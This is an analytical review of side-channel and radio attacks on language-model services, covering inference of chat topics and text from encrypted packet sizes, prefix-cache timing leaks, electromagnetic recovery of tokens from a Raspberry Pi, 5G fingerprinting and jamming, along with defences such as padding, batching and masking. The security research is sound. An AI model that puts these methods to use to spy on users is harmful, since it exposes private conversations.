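| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 1.0 | 93.4% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 17.7 | 84.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% |

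The same model leaked more from one provider than from another, so leakage depends on how a company serves a model as well as on the model itself. Sending several tokens at a time does not explain all the differences. Alibaba's service sent more than four tokens at a time and was among the most exposed, while Amazon's Nova Pro sent about one at a time and scored only 77.5 per cent.

The inference depended mostly on packet sizes. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100.0 per cent, while timing alone gave at most 64.3 per cent. Timing alone did not exceed 85.4 per cent for any of the 28 models.

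Someone who monitors a whole network will see very few conversations about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a more realistic case, with one such conversation among 10,000 others. The last column of the table gives these projections. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100 per cent when the classifier caught between 5 and 20 per cent of the target conversations. For eight of those models, it was still 100 per cent when the classifier caught 50 per cent of them.

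These projections need care because they rest on a fairly small number of background questions. If a classifier has recall r and wrongly flags a fraction f of background conversations, its precision at this imbalance is r / (r + 10,000f). For four models, the projected precision drops straight from 100 to 10.5 per cent at 50 per cent recall. The formula gives 10.5 per cent for one false alarm in about 2,340 questions, which is a fifth of the background set. A projected 100 per cent therefore apparently means that the classifier raised no false alarm in a test of about that size. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 2,340 would often pass such a test, and at 20 per cent recall its real precision would be under 5 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading the projections conservatively.

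The topic was also narrow. Most of the 100 phrasings ask whether money laundering is illegal, and the answers presumably resemble one another. A broad subject such as health would probably be harder to recognise.

A real attacker could do better than McDonald and Bar Or in some respects. When they collected 121,111 conversations with one model, accuracy kept rising with the amount of training data. Someone who watches the same user for weeks can also wait for several suspicious conversations before drawing a conclusion. McDonald and Bar Or expect multi-turn conversations to leak more but did not test any, so their results do not yet support Xie and colleagues' claim that an eavesdropper can piece together a long conversation.

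### Padding, batching and false packets

A service can reduce what its traffic reveals in three ways. Padding adds a random amount of filler to each token, which hides the token's length but not its timing. Batching holds back several tokens and sends them together, so there are fewer packet sizes and time gaps to measure. Packet injection mixes fake packets in with the real ones.

McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, which turned out to be a stubborn case:

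| Defence | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding, Microsoft's service | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens, OpenAI's service | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection, OpenAI's service | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The researchers simulated batching and injection on recorded traffic, but tested padding by switching a real feature on and off. Batches of five or more removed most of the risk for every model they tried except GPT-4o mini, and they could not explain the exception. Injection reduced the score of a size-based attack on Grok 3 mini from 90.0 to 72.1 per cent, but it typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

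A fall of four or five points in AUPRC means a much larger fall in precision on rare topics. The two GPT-4o mini rows in the earlier table are about five points apart in AUPRC, but their projected precision at 20 per cent recall is 100 and 1.5 per cent. This is why McDonald and Bar Or can judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques while calling it only a partial defence.

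OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. The attack results for all 28 models predate these fixes, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

Sending packets of one size at a fixed rate would hide nearly everything except the length of the whole answer. This takes much less bandwidth for text than for video. A 200-byte packet every 50 milliseconds comes to 4 kilobytes per second, which any working mobile data connection can carry. If the model ran faster than the fixed rate, the user would notice the delay more than the bandwidth use. The phone's radio would also have to stay active throughout.

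### Reconstructing the text

Zhang, Wu and colleagues built a system called NetEcho to recover both the question and the answer. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker signs up to the same service, asks thousands of questions on the subjects that users are likely to raise, and stores each conversation with its traffic.
2. A classifier assigns the victim's traffic to a topic and retrieves the stored conversations whose traffic looks most similar.
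3. A language model on the attacker's own computer writes an answer based on these examples. While it writes, the attacker's software rules out or penalises tokens whose lengths do not fit the victim's packets.
4. A second model guesses the question. The attacker sends the guesses to the service, keeps the ones that produce the most similar traffic, and repeats the process up to three times.

The tests used medical and legal questions, with ten topics each, across six combinations of model and interface. Each subject and combination had 100 victim conversations, for a total of 1,200. The reported success rate averages 95 per cent. A conversation counts as recovered if the reconstruction is at least 50 per cent similar to the original, averaged over question and answer, so the rate is not the proportion of text an attacker could read. The similarity scores compare characters, words and meaning.

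That threshold is low for these datasets. The medical questions followed a fixed structure, so any two of them looked alike. On average across the published scores, the conversations retrieved in step 2 were about 69 per cent similar to the victim's in the medical tests and 52 per cent in the legal ones, before the attacker had reconstructed anything.

The separate scores for the answers are better evidence that packet sizes reveal wording. On legal questions, the retrieved answers had a character-level similarity of 0.42 to the real ones. Reconstruction raised this to 0.86 for a GPT-based chatbot that sent one token per packet, but only to 0.49 for GPT-4o's API, which mostly sent two. Individual token lengths clearly help an attacker a great deal, at least when the attacker has already collected similar conversations from the same service.

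A larger test with 100 legal topics and 80,000 conversations cost about $1,000 in fees. By the same 50 per cent standard, the attack recovered 97.9 per cent of conversations with the chatbot and 87.6 per cent of those held through the API. Zhang, Wu and colleagues did not attack the official ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots, which they describe as using both batching and padding.

The most useful finding for edge networks is that even if a model provider batches or pads its output, a company that builds a chatbot on that model may use software that unpacks the output and sends the tokens to the user one at a time. The last part of the route, which includes the radio link, then has no such protection. Popular software for building these chatbots has no built-in padding, so an operator that serves an open model from its own edge server would probably have to add it.

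Padding also works better for some models than for others. Even when padding hides the lengths, an eavesdropper can still see how many tokens arrive together. Some services use speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. DeepSeek's models, which predict several tokens at once, produce a similar pattern. Zhang, Wu and colleagues used only the number of tokens in each burst to identify which of ten medical topics a conversation covered. They were right for 73 per cent of DeepSeek conversations but only 11 per cent of GPT-4o conversations, which is about the same as guessing.

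### Agents and self-hosted models

An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and uses tools such as web search. Its traffic has more structure than a plain chatbot's. A search produces a burst, a pause and a second burst for the summary, while image generation ends with a large download.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier called AgentPrint to tell 50 agents apart by the number and size of packets in successive time intervals. It identified the right agent 86.7 per cent of the time with only those 50 as candidates. The researchers wrote their prompts to trigger each agent's main function, which makes the agents easier to identify than they would be in casual use.

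Zhang, Deng and colleagues then tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used, because doctors and programmers, for example, rely on different ones. With 12 groups of occupations, the right group was among the top three guesses for 73.9 per cent of simulated users, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. These simulated users came from occupations with relatively high exposure to language models, and including all occupations lowered the figure to 58.9 per cent. For 49 real people, the figure was 69.1 per cent, based on which agents they preferred to use. Zhang, Deng and colleagues also write that traffic from an ordinary text chatbot reveals little beyond the length and frequency of conversations, but the Whisper Leak results contradict this.

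*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, by Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), covers models closer in size to what an edge server might run. The researchers hosted ten open models of roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters on a laboratory server and sent each one 60 prompts 100 times. A classifier identified the model from encrypted traffic alone with 95.7 per cent accuracy. Two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base were still easy to tell apart, because further training had changed how one of them answered.

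Identifying what the user wanted was harder. With six categories, such as summarising, coding and mathematics, accuracy was 67.4 per cent when the classifier was given only the responses, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. In a separate test with teams of agents, it picked the right task out of ten about 85 per cent of the time. These figures come from the detailed results, and the abstract gives higher ones of 97.7 per cent for the model, 76.7 per cent for the category and up to 90.7 per cent for the team's task.

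### Caches shared between users

An attacker can also learn about other people's prompts without seeing their traffic. Many prompts begin with the same text, so a server can shorten the prefill phase by reusing the keys and values it computed for an earlier prompt with the same beginning. This is called prefix caching. Some services also store whole answers and return them when someone asks a question with a similar meaning.

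Either method makes the response arrive sooner. An attacker with an account on the same server can send a guess and measure the wait. An unusually quick response probably means that someone has recently sent the same or similar text. With prefix caching, the attacker can extend a correct guess piece by piece. McDonald and Bar Or report that Zheng and colleagues used these timing differences in 2024 to infer other users' inputs.

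The attack requires no antenna and works even if the victim's link is encrypted. If the server covers only one neighbourhood, a correct guess may reveal more, since fewer people could have sent the prompt. However, the attacker's own radio link would make the measurement less precise. Reusing a few words saves so little time that ordinary variation in network delay could hide it, but reusing a long document saves much more. Operators can prevent the leak by giving each user a separate cache, though the server must then repeat some computation.

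### What is new compared with websites and videos

Researchers were inferring activity from encrypted traffic long before language models became popular. In website fingerprinting, the attacker visits a list of sites, records the traffic from each and looks for a match in the victim's traffic. Mansour Bahar and colleagues give the 200 most popular sites as an example of such a list. Video fingerprinting does the same with films or clips, whose changing bitrate produces a recognisable pattern.

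Both methods depend on content that already exists. The attacker can download the same page or film as the victim and expect similar traffic. A language model writes a new answer each time, so no collection will contain the victim's exact conversation. The classifier therefore has to recognise a subject from the traffic of conversations that were not in its training data. Whisper Leak showed that this is possible, at least for one narrow subject.

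Chatbot traffic also differs from video traffic in how finely it divides the content. A packet from a streaming chatbot may contain a single word, whereas a packet from a film contains a fraction of a second of video and its size doesn't reveal the dialogue. An attacker can therefore try to reconstruct a chatbot's sentences instead of only picking an item from a list. This supports the claim by Xie and colleagues that language-model traffic is unusually rich in meaning, but the cause is the way services stream text, and batching and padding can remove much of the attacker's advantage.

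Pouryousef and colleagues point to older studies of website fingerprinting, which found that laboratory accuracy may not carry over to real traffic and changing network conditions. The attacks on language models have not yet been tested in the same way.

### Do the results carry over to radio?

McDonald and Bar Or recorded traffic with packet-recording software on cloud machines, and Pouryousef and colleagues recorded theirs on their own server. None of these experiments captured traffic over the air.

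Wi-Fi should preserve most of the information. The device's address travels unencrypted, so a listener can separate one phone's traffic from that of others, and Wi-Fi encryption adds a constant amount to the size of each packet. But devices can merge small packets into one transmission, and a listener will miss some packets. Zhang, Wu and colleagues simulated such errors by deleting packets and swapping their order. When they did both at a rate of 5 per cent, topic recognition for medical conversations with the GPT-based chatbot was 95.3 per cent, but at a rate of 10 per cent it fell to 16.3 per cent. For DeepSeek's chatbot, it was still 97.6 per cent at the higher rate.

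Eavesdropping on 5G is harder, even once the listener can receive the signal. Mansour Bahar and colleagues explain that 5G encryption prevents an outsider from sorting packets into separate flows, so a recording mixes different apps and users. Scheduling messages, the control messages that announce transmissions, partly solve this because a listener can link each one to a phone. *Saflo* (2025) explains that these messages stay readable because 5G produces them in software layers below the one that encrypts user data. They give the direction and size of a transmission but do not name the app, so if the phone is playing music during a chat, the two kinds of traffic are mixed.

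These messages are enough to identify which app is in use. In *Scalable and Robust Mobile Activity Fingerprinting via Over-the-Air Control Channel*, Yoon and Hong (2024) ran eight video, music and calling apps on their own 5G test network, one at a time. Their receiver caught only about 5 per cent of the scheduling messages, but a classifier still identified the app with 91.5 per cent accuracy from 40 messages and 96.5 per cent from 100. Collecting 40 messages took less than 3 seconds for a Telegram call and more than 2 minutes for Spotify.

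Better receivers have since become available. 5G networks can scramble scheduling messages with two numbers that the phone may receive over an encrypted channel. Earlier tools had to guess these numbers, exploit a leak or watch the phone connect. *5GDescrambler* (Windisch and Strufe, 2026) showed that scrambling and encoding are both linear operations, so a listener can reverse them with algebra instead of trying the combinations one by one. The receiver failed on fewer than 1 per cent of message blocks at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.5 decibels or more, and worked on equipment from two commercial vendors. The receiver does not identify apps or conversations, but it removes the main reason Yoon and Hong had so little data. Preventing the attack would require a change to the 5G specification.

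*Robust and Precise Application Fingerprinting on 5G Physical Uplink Channel* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes Crosshair, an attack that identifies apps from the phone's radio transmissions, rather than the base station's, without decoding any messages. The phone uses more of the radio band when it has more data to send, so the width of the signal shows roughly how large each packet is. The phone also sends short acknowledgements of the data it receives, which show when data came from the network. With a directional antenna aimed at the phone, the attack told 78 apps apart with scores above 0.95 on a laboratory network. When training and testing took place in different radio conditions, a version that learned new apps from ordinary internet traffic scored between 60 per cent in very poor conditions and 97 per cent in good ones.

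Crosshair would reveal the length of a chatbot prompt and the timing of the response, but not the size of each token, because an acknowledgement does not indicate how much data arrived. Scheduling messages do include sizes, but only coarse ones, because a 5G base station allocates capacity in resource blocks of 12 narrow frequency bands. Over a slot of 14 symbols, at 2 bits per band per symbol, one block carries up to 12 × 14 × 2 = 336 bits, or 42 bytes. A three-letter word and a seven-letter word will often need the same number of blocks, and the base station can also combine several packets into one transmission.

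Timing should be preserved much better, because the models that Pouryousef and colleagues tested typically left 19 to 52 milliseconds between response packets, while a 5G slot commonly lasts half a millisecond. Since timing was the weaker clue in Whisper Leak, a 5G listener would probably do worse than a Wi-Fi listener against a service that sends unpadded tokens. The difference would be smaller against a service that pads them.

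Nobody appears to have tested whether language-model conversations can be inferred from 4G or 5G radio captures. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no such studies. The closest result is *FLINT* (2026), which uses 5G scheduling messages to infer the architecture of a model that several devices are training together, but this reveals nothing about what anyone has said to the model.

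## Electromagnetic leakage from the edge hardware

Processors emit weak electromagnetic signals as they compute, and these signals vary with the numbers being processed. An attacker who can record them does not need to intercept the radio link, so encrypting network traffic does not protect a prompt while the model is processing it.

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit moves electric charge, which creates a small magnetic field. Changing a register from 00000000 to 00000001 flips one bit, while changing it from 00000000 to 11111111 flips eight and takes more current. Attackers often assume that the signal grows with the number of flipped bits, known as the Hamming distance between the old and new values. The signal from a single flip is usually too faint to detect, but software can learn small, consistent differences from thousands of recordings. Researchers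 have long used this method to extract secret keys from encryption hardware.

### Why the last multiplication is a good target

Each pass of a language model ends with a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The model multiplies this list, h, by a vocabulary matrix W, which has one row for each token the model knows:

z = W h

The result, z, contains a score for every possible next token. In the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, h has 2,048 numbers and W has 128,256 rows, so this step takes about 263 million multiplications for each token.

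The multiplication is long, runs the same way for every token and reuses the 2,048 numbers in h for every row of W. It also comes just before the model chooses a token, so h contains most of the information about that choice. Since W is public for an open model, an attacker who can estimate h from the emissions can calculate the scores on another computer.

### The Raspberry Pi attack

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, using a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, running a compressed version of that Llama model. They placed a magnetic probe on the underside of the circuit board, opposite the processor, and connected it to a laboratory oscilloscope. Each recording, or trace, covered the 22.5 milliseconds of the last multiplication for one word.

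The researchers prompted the model to say "hello" followed by one of 50 keywords related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "HIV". There were 2,415 traces for each keyword, or 120,750 in total. The researchers used 70 per cent for training and split the rest between validation and testing.

Neural networks that received the raw traces identified the keyword only 5 to 7 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. The researchers then converted each trace into a spectrogram, an image of each frequency's strength over time, and gave it to an image-recognition network already trained on photographs. This raised accuracy to 97.2 per cent.

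Their second attack was not limited to a list of 50 words. It estimated h from the spectrogram, multiplied it by W and ranked all 128,256 tokens. For the 50 trained keywords, the correct token came first in 94.3 per cent of tests. This attack needed more training data:

| Training traces per word | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, choosing among 50 words | 66.1% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
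| Accuracy, full vocabulary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 89.9% | 94.3% |

Neither attack's top score shows that an attacker could read ordinary text. All of these traces came from one prompt template, and with a fixed template the model computes exactly the same hidden state each time it outputs "cancer". The software therefore only had to distinguish between 50 computations, and its training data included about 1,700 examples of each.

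In a real conversation, the hidden state also depends on the preceding text. Alhalawani and colleagues compared the model's actual hidden states, not estimates from emissions, across 17 templates. On a similarity scale where identical states score 1, the same word in different templates averaged 0.82, and different words in the same template averaged 0.71. The word therefore had only slightly more influence than the template.

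The full-vocabulary attack did much worse on 25 words that were not in the training data, and never ranked the correct token first. After the researchers improved the training method, the correct token was among the top 100 in 67 per cent of tests, with a median rank of 54. The guesses were often related to the right word. For "clinic", an earlier version suggested "doctor" and "patient". The attack can therefore reveal the subject of a conversation more easily than its wording. A language model might be able to pick the candidates that form a sensible sequence, as in the attacks on token lengths, but the researchers recovered only one word at a time.

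The researchers also tried to recover the prompt by training another model on about 2.55 million prompts paired with the hidden states they produced, then giving it hidden states estimated from the emissions. In 88.7 per cent of 1,024 tests, its reconstruction contained the exact keyword. Its mistakes included "influen" for "influenza" and "sleep" for "sadness". But the original prompts all had the same form and asked the model to repeat the keyword, so the keyword was also in the answer. Recovering a question about a painkiller would be much harder if the answer did not restate the question.

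The laboratory conditions also made the attack easier. The processor ran at a fixed 1,500 megahertz, whereas processor speed varies in normal use. An electrical signal from the Raspberry Pi marked the start of each multiplication, and a real attacker would not have this signal. A real attacker would have to train on a reference device and then attack a different one, but here the training and test traces came from the same collection. Alhalawani and colleagues expect that pattern matching could replace the timing signal and that training across several sessions would make the attack more robust, but they tested neither.

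### Graphics processors and shared servers

The Raspberry Pi ran a small model for one user on an ordinary processor. A shared edge server would probably use graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of multiplications at once, mixing their emissions.

GPUs are still vulnerable. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed a probe over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for edge devices, and extracted all 288 weights from the first layer of a small image-recognition network. Their method models the combined emissions of 32 parallel threads and needed 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average, compared with millions for an earlier attack. But the weights are the model owner's secret rather than the user's, and an open model's weights are already public.

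They also recorded Llama 3.2 running on an RTX 4090 gaming card, with an antenna 25 centimetres away and then a metre away behind glass. Each pass through the model was visible in the signal, so a listener could count the generated tokens. The input also measurably affected the signal, but detecting this took 50,000 traces, and the researchers filled each batch with 32 copies of the same input, which should strengthen the effect. They did not recover any words, and they describe exploiting emissions at this distance as "not yet practical".

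Attackers can identify the structure of a model from several metres away. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used a radio receiver to work out the number, types and sizes of a neural network's layers on five consumer GPUs. On one of these cards, they identified layers with 86.7 per cent accuracy at five metres, but only 42.3 per cent at seven. The attack also worked through a concrete wall. *Energon* (2025) showed that attackers can use power readings from a data-centre GPU to identify which model is running. Neither attack reveals what users write.

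Serving many users at once makes it harder to isolate one user's signal. In continuous batching, a server adds requests to a shared batch as they arrive and computes the next token for all of them together. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) found that GPU power largely depends on the number of active requests and whether any prompts are in the prefill phase.

A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose B users contribute equally strong, unrelated variations to the signal. For an attacker interested in one of them, the other users are noise, so:

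signal-to-noise ratio ≤ 1 / (B − 1)

With 32 users, the target's signal is about 15 decibels weaker than the other users' combined signal. Attackers usually reduce noise by averaging repeated measurements, but a service normally computes each word of an answer only once. Sharing the chip would protect the target less if a probe near one part of it picked up some users more strongly than others.

Batching does not guarantee privacy, however. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, inferred personal information from the built-in power readings of a data-centre GPU, an NVIDIA A100, rather than from electromagnetic emissions. They ran a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its internal networks, or experts, for each token. The choice of experts depended partly on the user's earlier text, so the same new text took slightly longer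 to process for some users than for others.

The researchers combined one target session with 15 copies of a known session and measured how long the batch took. They used that time to estimate the ages of 60 fictional people with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. In a version closer to a normal service, the error was 9.6 years. Each estimate took more than five minutes of repeated requests, and the attacker needed permission to add requests to the target's session.

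None of these experiments recovered a user's words from a GPU. Alhalawani and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Is this a main danger for edge networks?

Xie and colleagues give these emissions nearly as much weight as attacks on the radio link. They argue that hiding a wireless transmission would be futile if an attacker could still detect from the server's power use that the model was running. For their claims about leakage, they cite a 2013 introduction to a journal's special section and a 2020 paper on recovering neural networks from emissions, neither of which is about language models.

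The newer experiments support part of their argument. An attacker several metres away can use emissions to detect that a model is running, and sometimes to infer its structure. Detecting a running model matters mainly when someone wants to conceal the service, since people already know that a public chatbot is running. Only the Raspberry Pi attack, which used a probe against the circuit board, directly supports the more serious claim that emissions could reveal the data.

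The risk also depends on where the server is. An attacker might get within a metre of a server in a street cabinet, but would struggle to do so in the regional data centres that most operators prefer. Someone who can open the cabinet may also have easier options, such as stealing the storage or tapping an unencrypted connection inside.

A base station could also drown out the emissions. Horvath and colleagues recorded a signal at 2,565 megahertz, within a band that some 5G networks use. Next to a transmitter in that band, the signal would probably be much harder to detect. Xiao and colleagues found that even a busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer reduced their accuracy at identifying layers from 97.1 to 88.4 per cent.

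Ordinary edge computing has the same weakness, for the same physical reason. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) reviews several attacks that used power measurements to reconstruct the images that neural-network hardware was processing. Emissions from a language model could reveal more sensitive information.

### Dummy multiplications

Xie and colleagues propose keeping the server busy with dummy multiplications of random matrices the same size as the model's. An attacker should then be unable to tell real requests from fake ones.

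Their evidence is a graph of processor utilisation, the share of time the processor is busy. Each request produced a separate spike, but adding dummy work kept utilisation high, so the spikes no longer stood out. The graph does not show electromagnetic emissions or an attempted attack, and two programs can keep a processor equally busy while producing different signals. The Raspberry Pi attack also did not depend on detecting when the processor became busy, because it extracted information from a multiplication already under way.

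Xie and colleagues claim protection only against coarse-grained attacks and accept that a sophisticated attacker might still learn about individual tokens. They therefore also propose processing sensitive tokens faster, so that an attacker has less time to record the emissions, and they adjust processor speed together with transmission power.

Another experiment by Fu and colleagues shows that steady activity may not be enough to hide private information. They programmed a chip to run the same operations in the same order, with the same timing, whatever private information it was processing. Many repeated measurements of its power use still revealed which of four private facts was stored for 51 of 64 people, whereas guessing would be right for 16 on average.

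Dummy work could still help if it ran at the same time as the real work and added enough noise. Security researchers call this approach hiding. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) explains that attackers can generally overcome hiding by taking many measurements. That should be harder with a chatbot's answer than with an encryption key, because a device uses the same key repeatedly. Repeating the Raspberry Pi attack with dummy work running would test whether the noise is enough.

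If real requests occupy a server for a fifth of the time, filling the rest with dummy work requires five times as much computing. Xiao and colleagues warn that running dummy tasks alongside real ones can also slow the real ones considerably. On a busy shared server, other users' requests already provide some of the same noise. Xie and colleagues add that constant-power masking may fail for mixture-of-experts models, whose activity changes with the content.

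### Masking and shielding

Masking disguises the numbers themselves. Before the last multiplication, the server could choose a new list of random numbers, r, and split the calculation in two:

W h = W(h − r) + W r

The result is the same, but the processor never multiplies W by h directly. With suitable arithmetic, neither half reveals h on its own. The server has to do the multiplication twice and protect the final scores, and an attacker may be able to combine the signals from the two halves. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest masking and randomising the order of the calculations, but tested neither. New defences of this kind need testing against real attacks, because *Double Strike* (2026) broke a recent one that relied on approximate calculations.

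Metal shielding is simpler and does not slow the model. Xie and colleagues recommend it for individual devices or whole rooms, though they did not test it. Horvath and colleagues expect it to stop leakage at a distance, but consider it less effective against an attacker who can place a probe next to the chip. An edge server in an exposed location therefore needs a locked metal enclosure that can detect tampering.

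## Jamming and its effect on prompts, responses and split models

A jammer usually just wants to stop a prompt from arriving, whereas an eavesdropper wants to read it. Jamming requires no password or network membership, as *WiFiSpectralJam* (2026) notes of Wi-Fi. It affects cloud chatbots as much as models at the edge, since both use the same radio link. Xie and colleagues make the bolder claim that jamming a language-model service can change the meaning of a prompt or an answer.

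### Constant, reactive and control-channel jamming

The simplest jammers transmit noise continuously. A barrage jammer spreads noise over a whole band at once, while a sweep jammer moves a narrow signal rapidly across it. Ericsson's *Jamming attacks in 5G wireless networks* reports that a typical battery-powered handheld jammer transmits at 1 watt per band, while externally powered jammers can reach 10 watts or more. Some commercial jammers cover Wi-Fi and every mobile generation from 2G to 5G, so switching networks does not always help.

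A reactive jammer listens first and transmits only when there is a signal to jam, which makes it harder to detect (*ESWORD*, 2023). To jam one phone on a 5G network, the attacker also has to know when and on which frequencies that phone will transmit. In *When the UE Turns Adversary*, Alaimo, Dino and colleagues (2026) obtained this information from a compromised phone, whose software passed the base station's scheduling messages to the jammer. The phone had 4 milliseconds between receiving permission to transmit and transmitting, which gave the jammer time to match its noise to the phone's time slot and frequencies, even when the frequencies changed from slot to slot. This was a laboratory test with the jammer half a metre from the "phone", which was a software radio connected to a computer.

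Other jammers attack the control channels, which take up little of the signal but that phones need. In *5G NR Jamming, Spoofing, and Sniffing*, Lichtman, Rao and colleagues (2018) estimated that to block the channels carrying user data, a jammer's average power at the receiver would have to be about 80 per cent of the 5G signal's. The broadcast channel tells phones how to join the cell, so blocking it keeps new phones out. This would take only about 2 per cent if the jammer transmitted at exactly the right moments.

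*Jamming Attacks on the Random Access Channel in 5G and B5G Networks* (2026) describes an attack on the channel that phones use to request a connection. The attacker's device kept sending requests, which raised the base station's noise threshold and blocked a commercial Samsung phone's requests. Chatbot users may be more exposed to this attack than people watching a film, because a phone normally releases its radio connection after several seconds without traffic. Someone who stops to read a long answer may need the channel again to send the next question.

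### How much a jammer slows a prompt

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Model Partitioning and Resource Allocation*, simulated a jammer that interferes with devices as they send data to an edge server. They used two standard formulas:

SINR = p·h / (p_j·h_j + σ²)

rate = B·log₂(1 + SINR)

Here p is the device's transmission power, p_j is the jammer's, and σ² is the noise power at the server's antenna. The gains h and h_j are the fractions of the device's and the jammer's power that reach that antenna, and B is the bandwidth. In the simulation, the device transmits at up to 0.23 watts and the jammer at 1 watt. The bandwidth is 1 megahertz, the noise power is −110 dBm (a hundred-thousandth of a nanowatt), and the gain at a distance of d metres is 10⁻³ × d⁻³.

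If the antenna is 30 metres from the device and 60 metres from the jammer, it receives about 8.5 nanowatts from the device (0.23 × 10⁻³ / 30³ watts) and about 4.6 nanowatts from the jammer (10⁻³ / 60³ watts). The table compares a 2-kilobyte prompt (about 500 tokens) with the intermediate values for the same tokens in split inference, at 4,096 numbers per token and 16 bits per number.

| | No jammer | Jammer at 60 metres |
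|---|---|---|
| SINR | 852,000 | 1.84 |
| Rate | 19.7 Mbit/s | 1.5 Mbit/s |
| Time to send the prompt as text | 0.8 ms | 11 ms |
| Time to send the intermediate values | 1.7 s | 22 s |

Jamming that delays a chatbot's answer by 10 milliseconds, too little for users to notice, would delay the first word by 20 seconds with split inference. The jammer slows transmission by the same factor in both cases, but split inference sends about 2,000 times as much data.

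The formulas exaggerate the jammer's effect in two ways. Lichtman and colleagues list 256-QAM, which carries 8 bits per symbol, as the fastest modulation for 5G data. A device that sends one stream over 1 megahertz therefore cannot exceed about 8 megabits per second, however clear the signal, so the real drop would be from 8 to 1.5. In the example, the jammer also puts its whole watt into the device's 1-megahertz channel. If it spread that power evenly over 20 megahertz, the device could still send 5.2 megabits per second, and sending the intermediate values would take about 6 seconds.

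The rate formula gives a theoretical maximum, but real equipment fails sooner. Birutis and Mykkeltveit (2022) tested this in *Practical Jamming of a Commercial 5G Radio System at 3.6 GHz*. According to *On the Resilience of 5G NR Against Jamming* (Michaelides, Lula and colleagues, 2026), service became intolerable when the jamming was about 5 decibels stronger than the signal. At that level, the formula would still allow 0.4 megabits per second per megahertz, which is plenty for text. In the worked example, the jammer would reach that level by moving to about 33 metres from the antenna.

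### Tests on working 5G and Wi-Fi links

Few researchers jam real networks. Michaelides and colleagues explain that many countries ban jammers, that licences for experiments are expensive, and that a test could disrupt emergency calls. Most real experiments therefore use small private networks.

Bogucka, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies*, jammed a commercial Samsung phone on their own indoor 5G network. Without jamming, 95 per cent of test messages made the round trip within 40 milliseconds. Constant noise raised that time to 80 milliseconds, and noise that switched on and off every 100 milliseconds raised it to about 200. Switching is worse because the base station normally responds to interference by choosing a slower, more robust modulation, which takes several milliseconds. As conditions keep changing, the phone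 and base station have to resend more data.

*Colosseum as a Digital Twin* (2023) reports an experiment in which a wideband jammer cut the throughput of a real Wi-Fi link by 94 to 96 per cent, from 5–6 megabits per second to 220–290 kilobits per second. A chatbot that streams 300 bytes of text per second needs only 2.4 kilobits per second, so its answers could still get through, although probably with pauses. Sending a split model's intermediate values for the 500 tokens would take about two to two and a half minutes.

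Added delay matters more in split inference than in ordinary chat because the device and the server exchange data throughout the answer. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 8 to 9 tokens per second over an internet connection with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds, and projects 15 to 19 at 20 milliseconds. Each exchange yielded about 1.2 tokens and therefore took roughly 145 milliseconds, including about 65 that were not network delay. If the round trip rose to 200 milliseconds, as it did for the slowest messages under on-off jamming, the speed would drop to about 4.6 tokens per second.

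None of these jamming tests carried language-model traffic, and nobody appears to have published a test of a chatbot on a jammed radio link.

### Can jamming turn "do not" into "do"?

Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt in which "do not" arrives as "do", but they do not test it. For this to happen, interference would have to flip bits in the prompt in a way that produces the new wording, the damaged prompt would have to pass every check on its way to the model, and the model would have to act on it.

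Interference flips bits even when nobody is jamming, and the receiver's error-correcting code repairs most of these errors. When there are too many to repair, the decoder usually leaves many wrong bits scattered through the block, so interference is unlikely to change a single word and leave the rest intact.

The new wording is harder to explain, because flipping bits changes characters but does not remove them, so it cannot delete "not". It could turn all three letters into spaces, but that takes 12 specific flips. Replacing "not" with another word can change the meaning with fewer flips. "Not" and "now" differ by only two bits in the usual text encoding, so "Do not take these together" could become "Do now take these together". But if one bit in a thousand arrived wrong at random, the chance of both those bits flipping would be one in a million, and a 2-kilobyte prompt would contain about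 16 garbled characters.

The damaged prompt would also have to get past the radio link's checksum. When a block fails the check, the phone resends it, and the base station combines the attempts to improve its chances of decoding the block. If the attempts run out, it discards the block. Alaimo and colleagues saw these repeats in their experiment, where jamming made the phone transmit more often. The 24-bit checksum misses only about one corrupted block in 17 million, so a phone that sends one block per millisecond, with every block jammed, would get a corrupted one past it about once every five hours.

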